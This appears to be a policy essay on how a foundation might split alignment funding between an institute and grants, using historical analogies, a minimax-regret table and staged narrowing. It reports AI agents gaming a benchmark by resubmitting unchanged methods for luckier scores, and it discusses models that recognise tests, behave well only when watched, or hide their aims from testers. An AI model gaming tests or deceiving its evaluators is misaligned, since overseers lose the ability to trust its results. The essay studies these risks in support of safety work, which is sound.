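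The foundation does not know the whole field's budget either. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* calls the gap in capital between non-profits and AI companies enormous, but gives no figure for what the companies spend on alignment. More charitable money may arrive soon. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation made about $41 million in grants for all purposes in 2025. If it and others start giving much more to alignment, experienced researchers will probably become scarcer than money. Resolution says they are already a bottleneck, its own hiring may make this worse, and it does not plan to train beginners. A funder with £20 million might therefore do more good by paying for new researchers than by competing for established ones.

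### Whether anyone can tell that a method works

Alignment research now has one part with reasonably good tests and another with hardly any. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers work on the first part, in which AI agents tried to fix ten known faults, such as agreeing with users who are wrong, making up facts, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tried them on a small model, and received scores on three to five public benchmarks.

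A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. If it raised the result from 0.4 to 0.7 out of 1, it scored 0.5. Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root, so a method got zero overall if it failed to improve the result on just one benchmark.

For all ten faults, the agents' leading methods beat the untrained model on a further benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains also appeared in models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven faults for which experienced researchers proposed ideas, the best automated method beat the best human one. But the 28 researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' method was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues did not treat this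 as a direct comparison. The more useful result for a funder is that the tests could distinguish better methods from worse ones within hours.

They chose these faults because benchmarks for them existed. They left out scalable oversight and finding out what a model knows but does not reveal. They also did not check whether the improvements last through long further training on other tasks. One of the ten faults was deception, which sounds like the foundation's goal, but the benchmarks measured whether a small model would state something it knew to be false under pressure. A capable model that hides its aims from its testers is a different and harder problem.

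People disagree about how useful such tests are. Resolution thinks the companies' experiments are unlikely to give anyone confidence before superintelligence exists, and wants principled reasons to expect good behaviour in tests to continue where nobody can test. It concedes that its own proofs will depend on simplified assumptions and that it knows of no single approach that is highly likely to succeed. On present evidence, researchers studying the well-measured faults have something like the intermediate measurements that helped the wartime physicists. The rest of the field, including most of the foundation's project, is closer to biology in 1940.

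### What one approach costs

When a fault has a benchmark, trying another method costs very little. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour to run, and they paid human researchers $150 an hour. Five agents each working the maximum of 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the graphics processors that train the models. One researcher working the full eight hours on one idea would cost $1,200. At these prices, the arithmetic of parallel approaches implies that a funder should try a great many methods.

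Other work costs far more. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in computing credits per project, and the Alignment Project's largest grants were £1 million. The foundation could fund twenty grants of that size, or one institute with about a sixth of Resolution's funding.

People disagree about whether £1 million buys a serious attempt, and the answer probably differs between approaches. Resolution argues that companies may withhold their newest models from outside groups that lack strong security, and that automating research takes a lot of computing. A large organisation can spread both costs over several lines of work. If this is right, the foundation could fund twenty teams that cannot study the systems they most need to understand. But a mathematician working on the theory of debate may need little more than a salary and some colleagues.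 The advisers should estimate the cost of each proposal before they argue about the number of grants.

### Whether the approaches would fail together

Resolution thinks that most safety research at AI companies has "collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely experimental. It competes with those companies for staff, so it has an interest in saying this. But OpenAI wants uncorrelated work, which suggests that it shares some of the worry.

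Chen and colleagues saw a similar narrowing among their agents and attribute it to the dominant literature. For the habit of agreeing with users, 98 per cent of the proposed methods retrained the model on its own better answers. For power seeking, 95 per cent trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers.

The narrowing did not seem to hurt. Agents that explored more widely did not get better scores, and when Chen and colleagues removed the forum where agents shared results, the agents closed 17.1 per cent of the gap instead of 23.3 per cent. Each figure comes from a single run, so the comparison is only suggestive. The result fits later work on Zollman's model, in which sharing everything did little harm when the problem was easy and the data plentiful. When the agents had to propose unusual methods for two of the faults, the winning method did much better than usual in one behavioural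 audit and worse in the other.

However, all these methods depend on the benchmarks measuring what matters. If capable models learn to recognise tests and behave well only during them, a hundred methods with excellent scores could fail together. The unusual methods would fail too, since they were selected using the same kind of test.

The foundation can vary its grants more by writing down what each proposal assumes. For example, the UK AI Security Institute aims both to block dangerous actions and to design systems that never attempt them, and the first goal could succeed even if the second fails. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists the teams in Safeguarded AI, a British public programme that includes formal verification (proving that a system meets a written specification). Verification does not rely on benchmark scores, but it would be of little use if nobody could write an adequate specification.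 Ten grants divided among these three kinds of work would be a better hedge than twenty grants for improving benchmark scores.

### How much time there is

Resolution thinks superintelligence may arrive within the next few years. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey from April and May 2026, which used a demanding definition of AGI, the median expert expected it around 2050, assuming it arrives this century. Forecasts have also moved a lot. Hammond noted in 2023 that forecasters on the website Metaculus had moved their date for a weak form of AGI from about 2040 to 2026 within two years. By July 2026, the site's date had slipped to August 2028.

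If the foundation had three years, it would have to start its approaches at once, because it could not wait for one to fail before trying the next. It would also favour people who already know the field. If it had twenty-five, it could train newcomers, give small grants to strange ideas and wait for results. A short deadline is therefore a reason to put experienced people to work quickly, but not to back only one technical approach. An institute might still not finish in time, as van Merwijk's doubts about 40 leading researchers suggest.

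The board could plan for more than one date by paying for some work that would be useful within three years and some that would take ten, as long as each part is large enough to succeed.

### Choosing without agreed weights

If the advisers still cannot agree on how likely alignment is to resemble each historical case, the board can use a rule called minimax regret. For each case, the board calculates each plan's regret, which is how far its chance of success falls short of the best plan's chance. The board then chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest. The table applies this rule to the invented chances used earlier for the institute and the twenty grants.

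| If the problem is like | Chance, institute | Chance, grants | Regret, institute | Regret, grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Manhattan Project | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Molecular biology | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Neural networks | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Largest regret | | | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Minimax regret favours the institute, although equal weights favoured the grants by 0.33 to 0.30. Equal weights count the gaps in all three cases, and the grants' leads of 0.2 and 0.3 together outweigh the institute's single lead of 0.4. Minimax regret compares only the largest gap on each side, 0.4 against 0.3, so it makes no difference that the grants do better in two of the three cases.

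This means an adviser can't change the rule's choice by adding a duplicate case. Under equal weighting, the choice switched to the institute when the first adviser added Apollo with the same chances as the Manhattan Project. But a single extreme case can still decide the matter. If his colleague adds a class in which the institute has a 0.05 chance and the grants have 0.5, the institute's largest regret rises to 0.45 and the rule switches to the grants, however far-fetched her class may be.

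Adding another plan can also reverse the order of the first two. Suppose a third plan has a 0.7 chance if the problem is like molecular biology and 0.1 otherwise. The institute would now fall short of the best plan by 0.5 in the molecular biology row, so its largest regret would exceed the grants' 0.4, even though neither original plan has become better or worse. A more cautious rule, which picks the plan with the best worst case, would have chosen the grants from the start, because their lowest chance is 0.2 and the institute's is 0.1.

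The board should therefore settle on a rule before it sees the results. Otherwise, it could pick the rule that gives the answer it wanted. Minimax regret makes sense if the members cannot say whether one case is a better match than another. If they know enough to give the Manhattan Project a weight well below a third, using minimax regret would ignore that knowledge. A low weight seems reasonable for a project that depends on a test nobody yet knows how to build.

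### Starting several approaches and cutting some

Staged narrowing lets the board postpone part of the decision. To do this, the foundation has to hold back much of the money until the first results arrive. It also needs an early signal that separates good approaches from bad ones, and someone with the power and the will to cut the bad ones.

An invented example shows why it needs both. In it, exactly one of four approaches works, but nobody knows which. Following an approach to the end costs £10 million, including £2 million for an initial trial. The foundation could pick two at random and fund them fully, which gives it a 50 per cent chance of success. Or it could run all four trials for £8 million and spend another £8 million finishing the one that looks best. This staged plan succeeds only if the trials point to the right approach. If they do so 80 per cent of the time, the staged plan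 is much better. If the trials give no information, it succeeds only 25 per cent of the time, and the foundation would have done better to skip them.

Now suppose the trials are informative but the director cannot bring herself to close any team. She divides the remaining £12 million equally, so each team receives £5 million in total, and no team finishes.

Resolution's grant is partly staged, since $52 million of the $160 million depends on its hiring and its need for computing. These conditions keep the organisation from receiving money it cannot use, but they don't test whether its research is working, because a team can hire excellent people and still follow an approach that will fail. With twenty separate grants, each team can judge its own results, but nobody can move money from the failing teams to the others unless the foundation holds some back.

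The serious objection is that alignment research may offer no useful signal until it is too late to act on it. A method could work on every model that exists and fail on the first model able to deceive its testers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge much of this. Some failures are too rare or too new to have benchmarks, and others may appear only when an AI works on its own for days. A misleading signal could be worse than none, because if one of the four approaches taught models to hide their faults, it might win the trials by doing so.

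Teams may also aim at the signal instead of the goal. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of their agents' 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 of those cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Human researchers whose next grant depends on a score would face a similar temptation.

An early signal can still be useful without predicting final success. If a method cannot detect deception that researchers have planted in today's models, the foundation has some reason to stop funding it. Results on simpler tests can also predict results on more demanding ones. In Chen and colleagues' study, methods that scored higher on the benchmarks tended to do better in the open-ended audits, although training against just one benchmark did not produce improvements that carried over. In a further trial, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 improved an early version of Claude Opus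 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The improved version scored 65 per cent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released version. This is some evidence that a weaker system can help align a stronger one, though only for the same ten faults and across a small difference in ability.

The reply does not fully answer the objection. Early failure can also mislead, since some methods may need more capable models before they work. In debate, for example, weak debaters may miss flaws that the judge needs to hear about. The foundation could therefore quickly cut approaches that fail several different tests, and cut others only when researchers can explain why they will not work. It could also use part of the first stage to study how well early results predict later ones. Chen and colleagues suggest research on which short, cheap measures predict the results of long, expensive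 experiments, and the findings would help a foundation that plans to narrow its list.

Before the trials begin, the board should write down its criteria for cutting an approach and ask people who did not choose the approaches to apply those criteria. In the example, the foundation has £4 million left after finishing one approach. It could give that money to a separate board to keep one or two of the rejected teams working on a small scale, as the Navy did for thermal diffusion. Then, if the trials picked the wrong approach, somebody will still know how to continue with another.
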